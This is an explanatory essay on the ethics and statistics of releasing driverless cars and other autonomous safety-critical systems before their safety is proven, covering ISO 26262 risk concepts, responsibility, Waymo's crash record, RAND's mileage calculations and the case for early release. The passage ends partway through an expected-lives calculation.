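# Releasing safety-critical autonomous systems before their safety is fully assured: the responsibilities of engineers, companies and standards bodies

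## Autonomous safety-critical systems and the people who answer for them

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can kill or injure people. It is autonomous if it acts without a human responsible for operating it from moment to moment. Driverless taxis are the best-documented case, but aircraft automation and AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision) raise similar questions. Developers cannot fully show that such a system is safe before release, because some of the evidence comes only from use. Whoever decides whether to release it must therefore rely on incomplete evidence, and someone has to answer for the consequences.

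Several companies took such a decision in late 2026, when someone at each had to say yes or no to removing the human supervisor from its cars. On 24 November the carmaker Lucid, the self-driving company Nuro and the ride-hailing firm Uber announced that they had begun testing Lucid's Gravity SUVs in the San Francisco Bay Area with no human supervisor on board. More than 100 of the cars had been on public roads in San Francisco and Houston since January, all with a supervisor in the driver's seat until these tests began (Kothari, *Lucid Gravity Robotaxis Just Took A Major Step Toward Commercial Launch*). The companies plan to open a commercial service in the first quarter of 2027. Motional, Hyundai's robotaxi company, was already selling driverless rides in Las Vegas by 2 December, with only a handful of cars at launch (Dnistran, *Hyundai's Robotaxi Service Is Now Fully Driverless*). Its earlier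 test cars there had human monitors who could take control at any moment (TechSpot, *Robotaxi race heats up in Las Vegas as Hyundai and Uber enter*, 2026).

An automated vehicle (AV) has a computer that can carry out the whole driving task, with or without a human backup. *Ethics, Safety, and Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman, Kuipers and colleagues, 2021), a roundtable of engineers, a computer scientist and a lawyer, starts from the test that a vehicle is not autonomous if a person in the car, or one watching remotely, could be at fault for a mistake that leads to a crash. The Gravity was an AV all year, but it became an autonomous system only when the supervisor got out.

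Whether a company is right to remove the backup also depends on the roads and conditions in which the system will operate. Electrek reported that Nuro's California permit covers driverless testing in Santa Clara and San Mateo counties at up to 45 mph, day or night. Such limits roughly indicate a system's operational design domain (ODD), the road, weather and speed conditions for which its designers built it, though a regulator may allow less than the designers had in mind.

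### From hazard to risk

*A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (Nolte, Brettin and colleagues, 2025) explains the terms used to describe risk through the example of a car and a pedestrian. A hazard is a potential source of harm, which the main automotive safety standard defines as physical injury to people. Any car in traffic could hit a pedestrian, so the hazard is always latent. It becomes a hazardous event when the car does something dangerous near a pedestrian, such as failing to slow down properly. If nothing brings the event under control, the pedestrian is injured. Severity is the extent of that injury, and risk combines severity with the probability of the injury.

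That probability depends on how often the dangerous behaviour arises, how much time the car spends where it could hurt someone, and how likely it is that someone or something controls the event once it has begun. A backup driver increases the last of these. Suppose, using invented figures, that a car brakes too late for a pedestrian once in 10,000 hours and that the backup driver catches nine of every ten such failures. The car then hits someone once in 100,000 hours with the driver, and once in 10,000 hours without. A clean record from supervised testing could therefore mean either that the software rarely errs or that the backup drivers are good at their job.

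Engineers who follow ISO 26262, *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), use a similar structure. They rate each hazard by severity, exposure and controllability, and these ratings determine its integrity level, from A (least stringent) to D (most stringent). Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, warn that controllability may be hard to rate when the car has no driver.

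Residual risk is the risk that remains after all protective measures. For a car in open traffic it is never zero, and Nolte and colleagues note that a car cautious enough to bring it close to zero would lose much of the mobility people want from it. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025), a paper on how to structure safety arguments, recommends that developers state the residual risk openly, so that nobody expects them to promise zero risk.

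### What the human operator did

Designers of older safety-critical systems tried to specify every situation and relied on a person to handle whatever they had missed. Koopman says in the roundtable that they settled the easy ethical questions in the design and often left the hard ones to the operator.

For a car, that leftover work is considerable, and Koopman and Widen divide it into four jobs. The first is coping with objects and events that no engineer foresaw. The second is noticing when conditions have left the ODD, such as when heavy rain falls on a day forecast to be sunny, and responding reasonably. The third is taking account of the wider scene. A person who sees a building on fire a few blocks ahead will probably take another street, but a robotaxi may drive on and get in the way of the fire engines. The fourth is respecting law and ethics when they conflict, as when a driver puts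 two wheels over the centre line to avoid a downed power line.

When there is no driver, the software has to do all of this work, with some help from remote staff, and companies need to keep that staff small if the business is to grow. San Francisco's fire department reported 74 incidents in which robotaxis interfered with emergency work. In many cases of this kind, the car had stopped precisely to avoid a crash. Nobody showed definitively that any of the incidents injured a person, so they are hard to count as harm if harm means physical injury. But delaying a fire engine is plainly a safety matter.

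Driverless transport is not inherently dangerous. London's Docklands Light Railway has run without drivers since 1987, according to the National Engineering Policy Centre's *The journey to an autonomous transport system* (2020). But most existing transport automation is deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always give the same outputs, and on a road the system must anticipate the movements of many more people and vehicles in very little time.

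Keeping a person in charge also does not guarantee that they will keep using their own judgement. *Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2019) examines AI Clinician, a system that recommends fluids and blood-pressure drugs for intensive-care patients with sepsis. A doctor makes the final decision, but a busy doctor may come to accept the recommendations without question. The system's safety is also hard to assure before release, because the direct way to test its advice is to follow it, and that might harm the patient.

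### Specification, learning and assurance

To gain confidence in a system, engineers have long written down what it must do and refined this into requirements for smaller and smaller parts. They then build the parts and test upwards, checking each level against the matching level of the specification. The process forms a V when drawn as a diagram, and ISO 26262 uses this V-model as its reference. The tests justify confidence only if the specification describes what people want.

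Burton and colleagues call the difference between what people intend a system to do and what they have managed to specify the *semantic gap*. Every complex project has this gap, but it is wider for a driverless car because nobody can fully describe a city street in advance, the system is complex and changes, and it takes over decisions that used to call for interpretation and ethical judgement.

Developers who cannot write a rule for recognising pedestrians can use machine learning to train a network on examples instead, but this moves the difficulty to the verification side of the V. Burton and colleagues describe a network that gives an object in one video frame an 83 per cent probability of being a pedestrian. In the next frame, which looks almost identical to a human eye, it gives the same object a 26 per cent probability of being a human and a 67 per cent probability of being a road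 sign. Because no engineer wrote the rule behind these results, there is no rule to test against. The engineers have to show that the learned behaviour matches an intention they could not write down.

Marilyn Wolf, an embedded-systems engineer, gives another reason in the discussion among Koopman and colleagues. Conventional methods rely on continuity, which lets engineers infer how a system behaves near the points they have analysed. A modern learned system may give a completely different output after a very small change in input. Koopman's team found that a widely used vision system failed to detect people in high-visibility yellow clothing during long stretches of video, even though they filled much of the picture. Engineers can fix such a weakness once they know about it, but few testers would have thought to look for it.

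Mathematical proof does not solve the problem either. In 2020 the National Engineering Policy Centre judged that formal methods, which prove that software behaves as its designers specified, did not yet apply to driving software that learns the task end to end. Better proof tools would not be enough, because a proof also needs a specification.

Before releasing a system, a company needs *assurance*, or justified confidence that the system will behave safely. Developers usually present it as a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. If the evidence supports less confidence than the release decision requires, the shortfall is called the assurance gap. Test driving alone closes this gap very slowly because serious crashes are rare per mile.

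A developer can also reduce the problem by requiring less of the system. The usual ways, which Burton and colleagues describe, are to confine the car to mapped districts or mild weather, to restrict the learned components to narrow jobs and check them against other sensors, or to keep a human supervisor. Each adds expense or makes the system less useful. A company that removes the supervisor relies more on the other protections, which is a good reason to treat the removal as a new decision rather than the next item on a development schedule. The National Engineering Policy Centre similarly concluded that existing safety cases give assurance only up to a point, and that going further requires an active decision informed by the public, industry and policymakers.

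### The moral term in the definition of safety

ISO 26262 defines safety as the *absence of unreasonable risk*. Under the standard, a risk is unreasonable when people judge it unacceptable in a certain context "according to valid societal moral concepts".

Engineers can, at least in principle, estimate the other parts of the standard's definition of safety, such as severity, exposure and failure rates, because they can collect data on them, even if the data are poor. Data cannot show which moral concepts are valid, however, and the definition does not say whose concepts count or who does the judging. Calling a robotaxi "safe" in the standard's sense therefore involves a moral judgement that someone has made, whether or not they noticed.

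The lower links carry a restriction too. A hazard in ISO 26262 arises only from malfunctioning behaviour, a failure or a departure from design intent. Koopman and Widen read into this an assumption that a system which does exactly what its designers intended will be safe. (A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers incomplete requirements and technical limitations.)

A numerical benchmark could perhaps replace the moral judgement. Nolte and colleagues show that legislators have moved some way towards this. Under the United Nations and European Union rules for automated vehicles, a risk is unreasonable if it exceeds that of a competently and carefully driven manual vehicle. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires safety at least equal to that of careful and competent human drivers. The German implementing regulation is less consistent. One passage allows the general risk typical of local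 traffic, another requires more safety than human-driven vehicles provide, and others, read literally, allow no danger to life and limb.

These benchmarks make the judgement easier to inspect, but somebody still has to choose them. A careful and competent driver is a stricter standard than the average driver, since the average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) notes that every rationale for accepting risk that ISO 21448 lists needs a benchmark, and that the analysis can begin only after someone has selected one. Engineers also use "safe" to mean "safe enough", while Nolte and colleagues observe that the general public may well take it to mean "without risk". A company and its passengers can therefore agree that the cars must be safe but have different levels of risk in mind.

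### Four layers

Responsibility for that judgement runs through four layers: the individual engineer, the company, the social norms in the system's behaviour, and the standards body.

Engineers build and test the system, then give the company a safety case and an estimate of the residual risk. Managers can weigh only what they are told, so an engineer who understates a finding makes part of the release decision for them.

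The company then decides whether the evidence is enough to release the system, in which operational design domain (ODD) and with what human backup. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), an early public account of such a process, describes the robotaxi company's readiness review, which is built around avoiding unreasonable risk. Monitoring after release checks whether the cars meet the metrics on which the company based its approval.

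When a company approves a self-driving car for release, it also approves how the car will treat other people on the road, such as how much room it leaves a cyclist and whether it crosses a solid line to get around an obstacle or waits. Developers may write these norms as explicit rules, or the norms may be implicit in the training data, where even the developers would struggle to identify them. Either way, the norms apply to strangers who took no part in the decision.

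Committees at the standards bodies use experience of how autonomous vehicles behave, including crashes and blocked fire engines, to write common definitions and procedures. These are then used to judge whether an engineer's work is competent. The process is slow. ISO published the current edition of ISO 26262 in December 2018 and now lists its Part 3, on the concept phase of development, as due for revision.

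Regulators and courts exert outside pressure at every level, and the California permit shows that they matter a great deal. But engineers, companies and standards committees can each leave the question of how much risk is acceptable to someone else. Engineers leave it to management, and management cites the standard. The standards committee left it to society when it wrote "valid societal moral concepts", but the public takes no part in design reviews.

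### Responsibility before and after harm

Being responsible can mean having a duty or having to answer for harm. Before a car drives without a supervisor on board, an engineer has a duty to test it properly and report the results, and the company has a duty to decide well whether to allow this. These duties exist even if nothing ever goes wrong. After a car has hit someone, people also ask who must answer for the harm.

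Burton and colleagues give two necessary conditions for moral blame of this second kind, both of which go back to Aristotle. The person must have had relevant control over the action, and relevant knowledge of it and its likely consequences. Both conditions are in doubt when nobody is driving and even the makers cannot explain what the software did. If no one meets them, philosophers call this a responsibility gap.

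The gap may be narrower than it looks, because the two senses are connected. Burton and colleagues note that negligent ignorance is no excuse. Someone who did not know of a weakness because they skipped the test for it can therefore still be to blame. Someone also controlled the decision to remove the supervisor, even though nobody controlled the brakes at the moment of the crash.

Legal responsibility and moral blame can each exist without the other. A company may owe compensation to an injured pedestrian even if no one who works there deserves blame, and an engineer who kept quiet about a known weakness may deserve blame without having broken any law. Legislators sometimes bring the two closer together. The British Act makes it an offence to give false or misleading information about the safety of an automated vehicle, but allows a defence for those who can prove that they took reasonable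 precautions and exercised due diligence. A court hearing that defence has to examine what the accused did beforehand.

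## How much can be known about safety before release

A death rate, a distance and a little probability are enough to work out how slowly test driving closes the assurance gap.

### Counting death-free miles

If a fleet causes r deaths per mile, at a constant rate and with each death independent of the others, the chance of driving one mile without a death is 1 − r. The chance of driving n miles without one is therefore (1 − r)^n, which for a very small r is almost exactly e^(−rn). At one death per 100 million miles, a fleet that drives 100 million miles has a 37 per cent chance of killing nobody. A clean record over that distance is therefore weak evidence that the fleet's true death rate is lower.

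To show with 95 per cent confidence that a fleet's true death rate is below r per mile, the fleet must drive far enough without a death that a fleet with rate r would have only a 5 per cent chance of doing the same. The chance of no deaths in n miles at rate r is e^(−rn). Setting this equal to 0.05 gives rn ≈ 3, so n ≈ 3/r. The US had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, which makes the required distance about 275 million miles. Kalra and Paddock published this figure in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research institute RAND, and calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover the distance.

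The figure of 275 million miles applies only if nobody dies during the test. Even a car five times safer than the average human driver would have a 45 per cent chance of at least one death over that distance. After one death, the developer has to calculate the probability that a fleet with a death rate of r per mile would have at most one death in n miles, which is e^(−rn)(1 + rn). That probability falls to 5 per cent only when rn reaches 4.74, which takes about 435 million miles at the average human driver's death rate. A second death raises the requirement to about 578 million miles.

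A car that is only slightly safer than human drivers will very likely fail this kind of test. If it is 20 per cent safer, it has about a 9 per cent chance of driving 275 million miles without a death. Its developer then has to wait for enough deaths to show that the car causes fewer than human drivers would over the same distance. The expected number of lives saved grows in proportion to the distance driven, while the random variation in deaths grows only with the square root of the distance, so the saving can eventually be distinguished from chance. An improvement half as large takes roughly four times as many miles to detect.

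Kalra and Paddock estimate that a fleet would have to drive 5 billion miles to have an even chance of demonstrating a 20 per cent improvement over human drivers. Over that distance it would cause about 43 deaths, compared with 54 for human drivers. An 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement would take 11 billion miles, or 215 billion if the improvement were only 5 per cent.

In December 2025, Derek Jones, who writes about evidence in software engineering, called one of the report's results silly on a safety engineers' mailing list. The result was that 100 cars would take 400 years to drive the 8.8 billion miles needed to measure a human-like death rate to within 20 per cent. Jones asked why anyone would use only 100 cars, when 100,000 cars driving an hour a day could do it in 14 years. Strigini (2025) replied on the same list, in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, that the calculation concerns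 whether to allow mass operation in the first place. The US regulator faces the same problem with airliners. It knows from the statistics that most large types have had few accidents, but when it certifies a new type it has to judge whether this one will be among the exceptions.

### What Waymo's record shows about deaths

Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver by the end of June 2026, the latest date its safety page covers. This is almost exactly the distance in the RAND calculation. Waymo reports that its cars had 55 fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, a reduction of 95 per cent. That implies about three such crashes, compared with 58 expected for human drivers. In March, Waymo (2026) put the reduction at 92 per cent, based on 170 million miles.

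Three crashes is a small count, but chance is a poor explanation for a gap this large. A 95 per cent confidence interval for a count of three runs from about 0.6 to 8.8, and even 8.8 crashes would be 85 per cent below the benchmark. There is more data on less serious injuries. Waymo reports 82 per cent fewer crashes with any injury, a difference of 841 crashes.

Deaths are harder to count. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), found no fatal crash of any company's highly automated cars in the federal reports from July 2021 to December 2024. Waymo gives no separate figure for fatal crashes since then. But its "serious injury or worse" category includes deaths, so its published record can contain at most about three fatal crashes. (Waymo leaves a crash out of the category if it has not obtained the police report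 in time, so the true number could be higher.)

The table applies the earlier arithmetic to each possibility, assuming one death per fatal crash.

| Deaths in 271.3 million miles | Highest death rate not ruled out at 95 per cent confidence, per 100 million miles | Miles needed to show a rate below 1.09 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.10 | 275 million |
| 1 | 1.75 | 435 million |
| 2 | 2.32 | 578 million |
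| 3 | 2.86 | 711 million |

*Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, a paper by Scanlon, Kusano and other Waymo staff, gives the US death rate in 2024 as 1.20. With no deaths, Waymo's record would be just long enough to show a rate below that figure, but not quite long enough to show one below the 2013 figure. With a single death, it could show neither. Waymo says on its safety page that it has not driven far enough to find a statistically significant difference in deaths.

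The national rate is also an unfair comparison. When two human-driven cars collide and someone dies, the statistics count one death against the miles of both cars. If a human-driven car hits a Waymo and someone dies, the death counts against Waymo's miles alone. The same problem affects every crash statistic of this kind, so Waymo's benchmark counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes. In 2022 the US had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, and a robotaxi fleet has to be compared with the second number.

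Cars that cause so few serious injuries will probably also cause fewer deaths. This is least certain for crashes that the software can do little to prevent. Waymo's cars had 9 head-on crashes in which an airbag inflated, compared with 13 predicted, and 19 secondary crashes (in which an earlier collision leads to another), compared with 30 predicted. Neither difference is statistically significant. For crashes at intersections, the figures were 12 compared with 241 predicted.

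Waymo's method classifies a crash by the worst injury to anyone in the whole sequence, whoever was at fault, so two crashes since the end of June may well enter its serious-injury count. In July, a car in Los Angeles struck a pedestrian, then crossed the centre line and hit a Waymo (The Machine Record, *A car that had struck a pedestrian on Venice Boulevard*). In Phoenix on 16 November, a four-vehicle crash injured three people, one of them with life-threatening injuries (Wong, 2026, *Crash involving Waymo cars in Phoenix injures 3*). According to The Machine Record's *A four-vehicle crash involving two Waymo robotaxis stopped at an intersection*, video showed an oncoming car hitting one of the stopped Waymos at speed, and a local station reported that the person in critical condition was that car's driver.

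### The human benchmark and its critics

Waymo predicts how many crashes human drivers would have had using police-reported crashes and estimated mileage in the counties where it operates. It keeps only passenger vehicles, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its own cars drive most. It also raises the human figure for injury crashes because an estimated 32 per cent go unreported, but it does not adjust the figure for serious injuries.

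The benchmark for serious crashes depends heavily on location, at 0.39 per million miles in San Francisco and 0.10 in Phoenix. Scanlon and colleagues describe a San Francisco automated fleet that first drove in areas safer than the county average. After its commercial launch, the fleet moved into busier districts, where the predicted human crash rate was more than 30 per cent above the county average. Some differences remain uncorrected because nobody has the necessary data on human mileage, including how much people drive at each time of day.

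The benchmark also includes every human driver, drunk or sober, in cars of every age, because Waymo wants to measure its effect on roads as they are. Its figures therefore cannot show that Waymo's cars meet a legal standard such as Britain's, which refers to careful and competent drivers. Waymo does compare its software with an attentive, unimpaired driver in tests before release, but it cannot make that comparison using crash rates, because nobody records how many miles people drive in that state.

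Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, raise a related objection about what they call a risk subsidy. A new robotaxi might have fewer crashes than an average car only because it has automatic emergency braking, even though its software drives worse than a person would in the same vehicle. Insurance claims suggest that Waymo's safety record does not depend only on such features. A study by the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo covered 25.3 million miles and found 92 per cent fewer injury claims than for human-driven cars in general, and 90 per cent fewer than for recent models, which often have these features.

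The IIHS study is the best outside check so far. Automated-vehicle companies had to report almost any contact, while people often fail to report real crashes. To make the figures comparable, Teoh and two colleagues read the description of each automated-vehicle crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. Of the 736 crashes, 22 per cent met that test, and 64 of these involved driverless Waymos. Smart Cities Dive gives the resulting rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, a reduction of 68 per cent. The reduction in injury crashes was 81 per cent (IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026)).

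The results differed between cities. Waymo's rate was 76 per cent lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35 per cent lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4 per cent higher, although Waymo had driven only about 555,000 miles there during the study (Collision Repair Mag). The San Francisco result may be partly due to IIHS comparing Waymo with drivers across the whole urban area, without weighting the figures towards the dense districts where Waymo drives most.

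An outside check of this kind still depends heavily on the companies. IIHS took the mileage from Waymo, and operators write the crash descriptions. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) used a language model to apply a similar test of whether a crash was worth reporting. The model classed 46 per cent of the crashes with police involvement as not worth reporting because the descriptions omitted the facts that would have changed its answer. The IIHS count could be too low for the same reason, though IIHS counted every crash with a recorded airbag deployment regardless of the description.

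Jang also found that about half of driverless cars in crashes had nobody inside. Among the more serious crashes, 28 per cent of those involving driverless cars injured someone, against 66 per cent of those with human drivers. When Jang counted only automated cars with people inside, the share rose from 28 to 44 per cent. Empty cars therefore explain about 42 per cent of the gap, and that part of it isn't evidence of better driving. Waymo replies to this objection by pointing to airbags, which inflate whether or not anyone is in the car. Crashes with an inflated airbag in any vehicle are also down by 82 per cent, so empty cars are unlikely to account for most of the overall result.

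The US insurers' trade association NAMIC argued in July 2026 that insurers still lack credible claims data on how often automated cars crash, how badly, why, and what the repairs cost (Washington (2026), in *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments*). A larger limitation is that all these favourable results concern Waymo, so a regulator cannot simply apply them to another company's cars. IIHS found 50 reportable crashes involving Cruise cars and 10 involving Zoox cars, but neither company had published the mileage needed to calculate crash rates.

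### Why past miles may not carry over

The 3/r rule assumes that the death rate stays constant. Human drivers as a group change slowly enough for insurers to treat their risk as roughly stable, but a software update can change every car in a fleet at once. Waymo's record combines the miles driven by every version it has used without a driver. The company correctly explains that splitting the miles by version would leave too few for reliable statistics, but the combined average may be a poor guide to the safety of the version now on the road.

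Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, examines how much an insurer setting a price for one city should rely on that city's own crashes and how much on the average across all cities. Using 648 Waymo crashes over 116 million miles in four metropolitan areas, the model gave a city's own record a weight of only 0.12 to 0.46, so each city's estimate depended more on the average than on its own record. Any one software version has driven even fewer miles in a given city, and there are no miles from a city the cars have not yet entered.

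A new place may also have conditions that are missing from the record. None of the cities in Waymo's figures gets appreciable snow, so hundreds of millions more miles in Phoenix would not show how the cars handle it. Waymo leaves freeway driving out of the comparisons on its safety page because its cars have driven only limited distances on freeways.

The human benchmark also changes over time. US traffic deaths fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, and the rate was 1.20 in 2024. Kalra and Paddock treated the human rate as fixed and known to keep their estimates low. Allowing for uncertainty in that rate would further raise the test mileage required.

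The assumption that deaths are independent may also be wrong. Every car in a fleet runs the same driving software, and Koopman and Widen warn that one event, such as a faulty update, a power cut that puts out the traffic lights or an overloaded mobile network, could cause many severe crashes at once. In an invented example, a fleet causes one death a year through ordinary errors, and once every ten years a bad update kills 30 people before the company withdraws it. The fleet causes four deaths a year on average, but only one in nine years out of ten. A larger fleet would accumulate miles faster, but the bad update would be no more likely to show up before it does harm.

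### Simulation and test tracks

Simulation lets a developer test rare and dangerous situations without hurting anyone. Engineers can simulate a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked van thousands of times, varying the speed and the light. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and put its software in the place of each driver. In simulation, the software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated it, and 82 per cent of crashes when it replaced the other driver.

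Testing the software in simulations of crashes that human drivers caused provides evidence about deaths that road miles do not yet provide. But because the test starts from those crashes, it cannot show how often the software would cause a fatal crash that no human driver would. The results also depend on how accurately the simulator represents the sensors, the car and the people around it.

*Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2020) reports problems in testing even a modest system, a golf cart whose software recognised cars and pedestrians and set its speed accordingly. In the fully virtual tests, the simulator processed only about 57 seconds of driving per minute, so it fell further behind as each test went on. The timing also varied between runs, so the same test could give different results. If the cart behaved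 differently after a software change, an engineer could not be sure that the change was the cause.

The team then put the real cart on rollers in a small laboratory and placed a printed picture of a car in front of it. The software often classified the picture as a bed, probably because of the white space around the car, and sometimes identified nearby equipment as a fridge. The laboratory contributed a good deal to these mistakes, but the cart also had faults of its own. After a single mistaken braking signal, it had to stop completely before it could accelerate again, and its laser sensor could miss an obstacle in the camera's blind spot. Neither fault had appeared in the virtual tests. Many of the problems the team found had nothing to do with machine learning but undermined confidence in the test equipment, so even a good result would have been hard to trust.

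Track tests use real sensors and brakes in real weather, away from the public. But engineers have less control over conditions than in a simulator, and find it harder to repeat a test exactly or trace a fault to its cause. The track also presents only the situations that somebody staged or that happened to arise. Each method can expose faults that another would miss, which is a good reason to use all of them. Bloomfield and colleagues considered it an open question how to combine the results into a single level of confidence.

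### Starting from prior confidence

Aviation engineers faced this problem long before robotaxis existed. A common target for the most critical aircraft systems is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the 3/r rule, showing this by testing alone would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years for one aircraft. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued in 1993 that testing therefore could not measure the reliability of the software in such systems. They also rejected the popular solution of having separate teams write several versions of a program and assuming that the versions would fail independently, because testing could not establish that independence either.

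In the same year Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini analysed the problem using Bayesian methods, which start with how probable a claim was before a test and calculate how much the test should change that probability. Strigini recalls that they found an aircraft's flights before certification add almost nothing to confidence in a one-in-a-billion claim. They also judged that the other evidence engineers offered was too weak to justify such a claim.

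Test miles are more useful under this approach when the target is less extreme. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a new robotaxi is either good, with 0.2 deaths per 100 million miles, or bad, with 2. A good car is about six times as likely as a bad one to drive 100 million miles without a death. After 100 million death-free miles, engineers who began 50 per cent confident that the car was good should be 86 per cent confident, and those who began at 90 per cent should be at 98. After only 10 million, they would be at about 55 and 92 per cent, so their confidence would still come almost entirely from what they believed before the test.

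Strigini and his colleagues later applied this reasoning to the RAND problem. He considers it more realistic than counting miles alone, because every developer takes many precautions before putting a car on the road. It also helps with software updates, since later work addresses how much confidence should remain after a change in the car or its use. However, the starting figure is hard to justify. A developer might start at 90 per cent because of careful design, analysis and testing, which justify some of that confidence, or merely out of optimism, and the formula will give nearly the same answer. Strigini concludes that strong claims remain hard to prove and that confidence after safe operation depends heavily on confidence before it.

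Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. Its cars drove 74,000 miles there without a human driver that year, according to figures that Teoh and colleagues cite. Even if nobody died, that distance could rule out only death rates above about 4,000 per 100 million miles, thousands of times the human rate. Waymo had to base its case for release on supervised driving, simulation and analysis, because the record that now makes the decision look sound came from driving after the release.

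Waymo separates the two kinds of evidence in its own procedures, and uses the crash record only to check a safety case after release. Kalra and Paddock reached a similar position through their calculations. They expected uncertainty to remain whatever methods developers used, and suggested pilot studies before widespread use, with developers, insurers, government and consumers sharing the liability. A pilot, like the staged releases that companies now use, limits how many people face the risk while evidence accumulates. People near the first cars still face that risk when the least evidence is available. Whether the expected benefit to later road users can justify this is a moral question that more driving data can't settle.

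## Whether expected benefit justifies early release

The case for releasing driverless cars early is that people die in ordinary traffic while a better car is still being tested. More than 37,000 people died on US roads in 2016. That year Mark Rosekind, the head of the US road safety regulator, asked how many lives the country might lose by waiting for perfect cars. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes how two RAND researchers, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, tried to answer his question.

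### The cost of waiting

In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Kalra and Groves compared allowing the sale of automated cars once they are 10 per cent safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75 or 90 per cent safer. Across 500 scenarios, waiting never led to fewer deaths in the long term. The totals ranged from about the same to more than half a million higher. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save "hundreds of thousands" of lives* quotes their finding that earlier release also saved more lives in the short term under nearly all conditions.

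The arithmetic behind such a comparison is simple. Each year's deaths are the miles people drive multiplied by their death rate per mile, plus the miles computers drive multiplied by theirs. Knowing how these numbers will change over several decades is difficult. The model described in Kalra and Groves (2017), *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, does not forecast them, so users have to supply how fast total driving grows, how much safer human-driven cars become, how quickly and widely automated cars spread, how much extra travel they cause, how safe they are at first and later, and whether owners can upgrade older ones.

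In one RAND scenario, cars that are 10 per cent safer than the average driver go on sale in 2020. Most buyers are wary, and automated cars take 40 years to reach 80 per cent of all miles driven. But the cars improve with experience, and by 2035 they are about 90 per cent safer than today's drivers. By 2070 they have saved an estimated 1.1 million lives. In a contrasting scenario, regulators insist on near perfection and the cars go on sale in 2040. People adopt them faster, so they reach 80 per cent of miles in 30 years, but by 2070 they have saved 580,000 lives, 520,000 fewer than in the first scenario.

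Early release is supposed to help by putting safer cars on the road sooner and by giving developers more miles to learn from. In these two scenarios, the learning probably matters less than the head start. The cars are nearly perfect by 2035 with early release and by 2040 with later release, so wide use speeds up their improvement by only about five years, while the launch dates are 20 years apart. The case for early release is therefore hard to dismiss as optimism about machine learning. The deaths that a delay causes are also easy to overlook, because nobody can know that an automated car would have avoided a particular crash in ordinary traffic.

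The argument depends on the car being 10 per cent safer when it goes on sale. Kalra and Groves assume this, although RAND acknowledges that there is no accepted way to tell when a car has reached such a threshold. Cars would have to drive roughly 20 billion miles to have an even chance of demonstrating 10 per cent fewer deaths, based on the calculations in Kalra's earlier report with Paddock.

The benefit of early release also depends on how the cars improve. Kalra and Groves found that waiting might cost few lives if the cars could improve rapidly without wide use. They thought this implausible in 2017, but it looks more plausible now. Waymo achieved its 95 per cent reduction in serious-injury crashes while driving less than 0.01 per cent of the distance that Americans drive in a year. A strict threshold might therefore have delayed a careful company by much less than 20 years, although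 Waymo collected those miles through a gradual public release.

Kalra thought the right safety threshold for release was probably somewhere between "just better than average" for a human driver and nearly perfect. She warned that a backlash after a crash, even one involving a relatively safe car, could halt the industry and lead to more deaths than any other outcome. RAND disclosed that her spouse was then president of the self-driving company Nuro, and stated that neither he nor his employers had influenced the work.

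### A positive balance of risks

In 2016 Germany's transport minister appointed a commission on the ethics of automated driving under Udo di Fabio, a former constitutional court judge. Its members included philosophers, lawyers, car company executives, a consumer advocate and a bishop. Its report, *Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), contains 20 rules. Rules 2 and 3 deal most directly with release.

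Under rule 2, the state may license automated systems only if doing so promises "at least a diminution in harm compared with human driving", which engineers now usually call a positive risk balance. Under rule 3, the state is responsible for licensing and monitoring the systems, and risks that technology cannot remove are no reason to keep the cars off the road if the balance of risks is fundamentally positive.

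Rule 3 matters because, as Nolte and colleagues warn, stricter regulation that treats every risk as intolerable could leave developers unsure of their legal position and, in the worst case, prevent them from introducing automated cars.

Rule 2 makes a positive risk balance necessary for a licence, but the Commission does not treat it as sufficient. Rule 5, for example, also calls for defensive driving that poses as little risk as possible to vulnerable road users. Rule 6, however, supports release, since it allows that society may have a duty to introduce automated driving if this can prevent harm.

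The Commission and RAND would agree about a car known to be 10 per cent safer than human drivers, but they might disagree about one that is less safe today and would improve quickly once on the road. Koopman and Widen describe a utilitarian argument, one that judges a policy by its total effect on welfare, for accepting more deaths now to reach a much safer future sooner. Rule 2 seems to exclude this, because it puts the protection of individuals ahead of all other utilitarian considerations. But the rule's word "promises" does not specify when the reduction in harm has to arrive, or how sure of it the regulator has to be.

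### How much confidence a release needs

The confidence a regulator needs depends on how bad the outcome will be if the forecast is wrong. Suppose that 40,000 people die on a country's roads each year, roughly the US figure, and that 4,000 of these deaths fall in the tenth of driving that computers are about to take over. A system that is 10 per cent safer than human drivers will save 400 lives a year. One that is 50 per cent worse will cost 2,000. If these are the only possibilities, and p is the probability that the system is the safer one, the expected number of lives saved in a year is

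400p − 2,000(1 − p).
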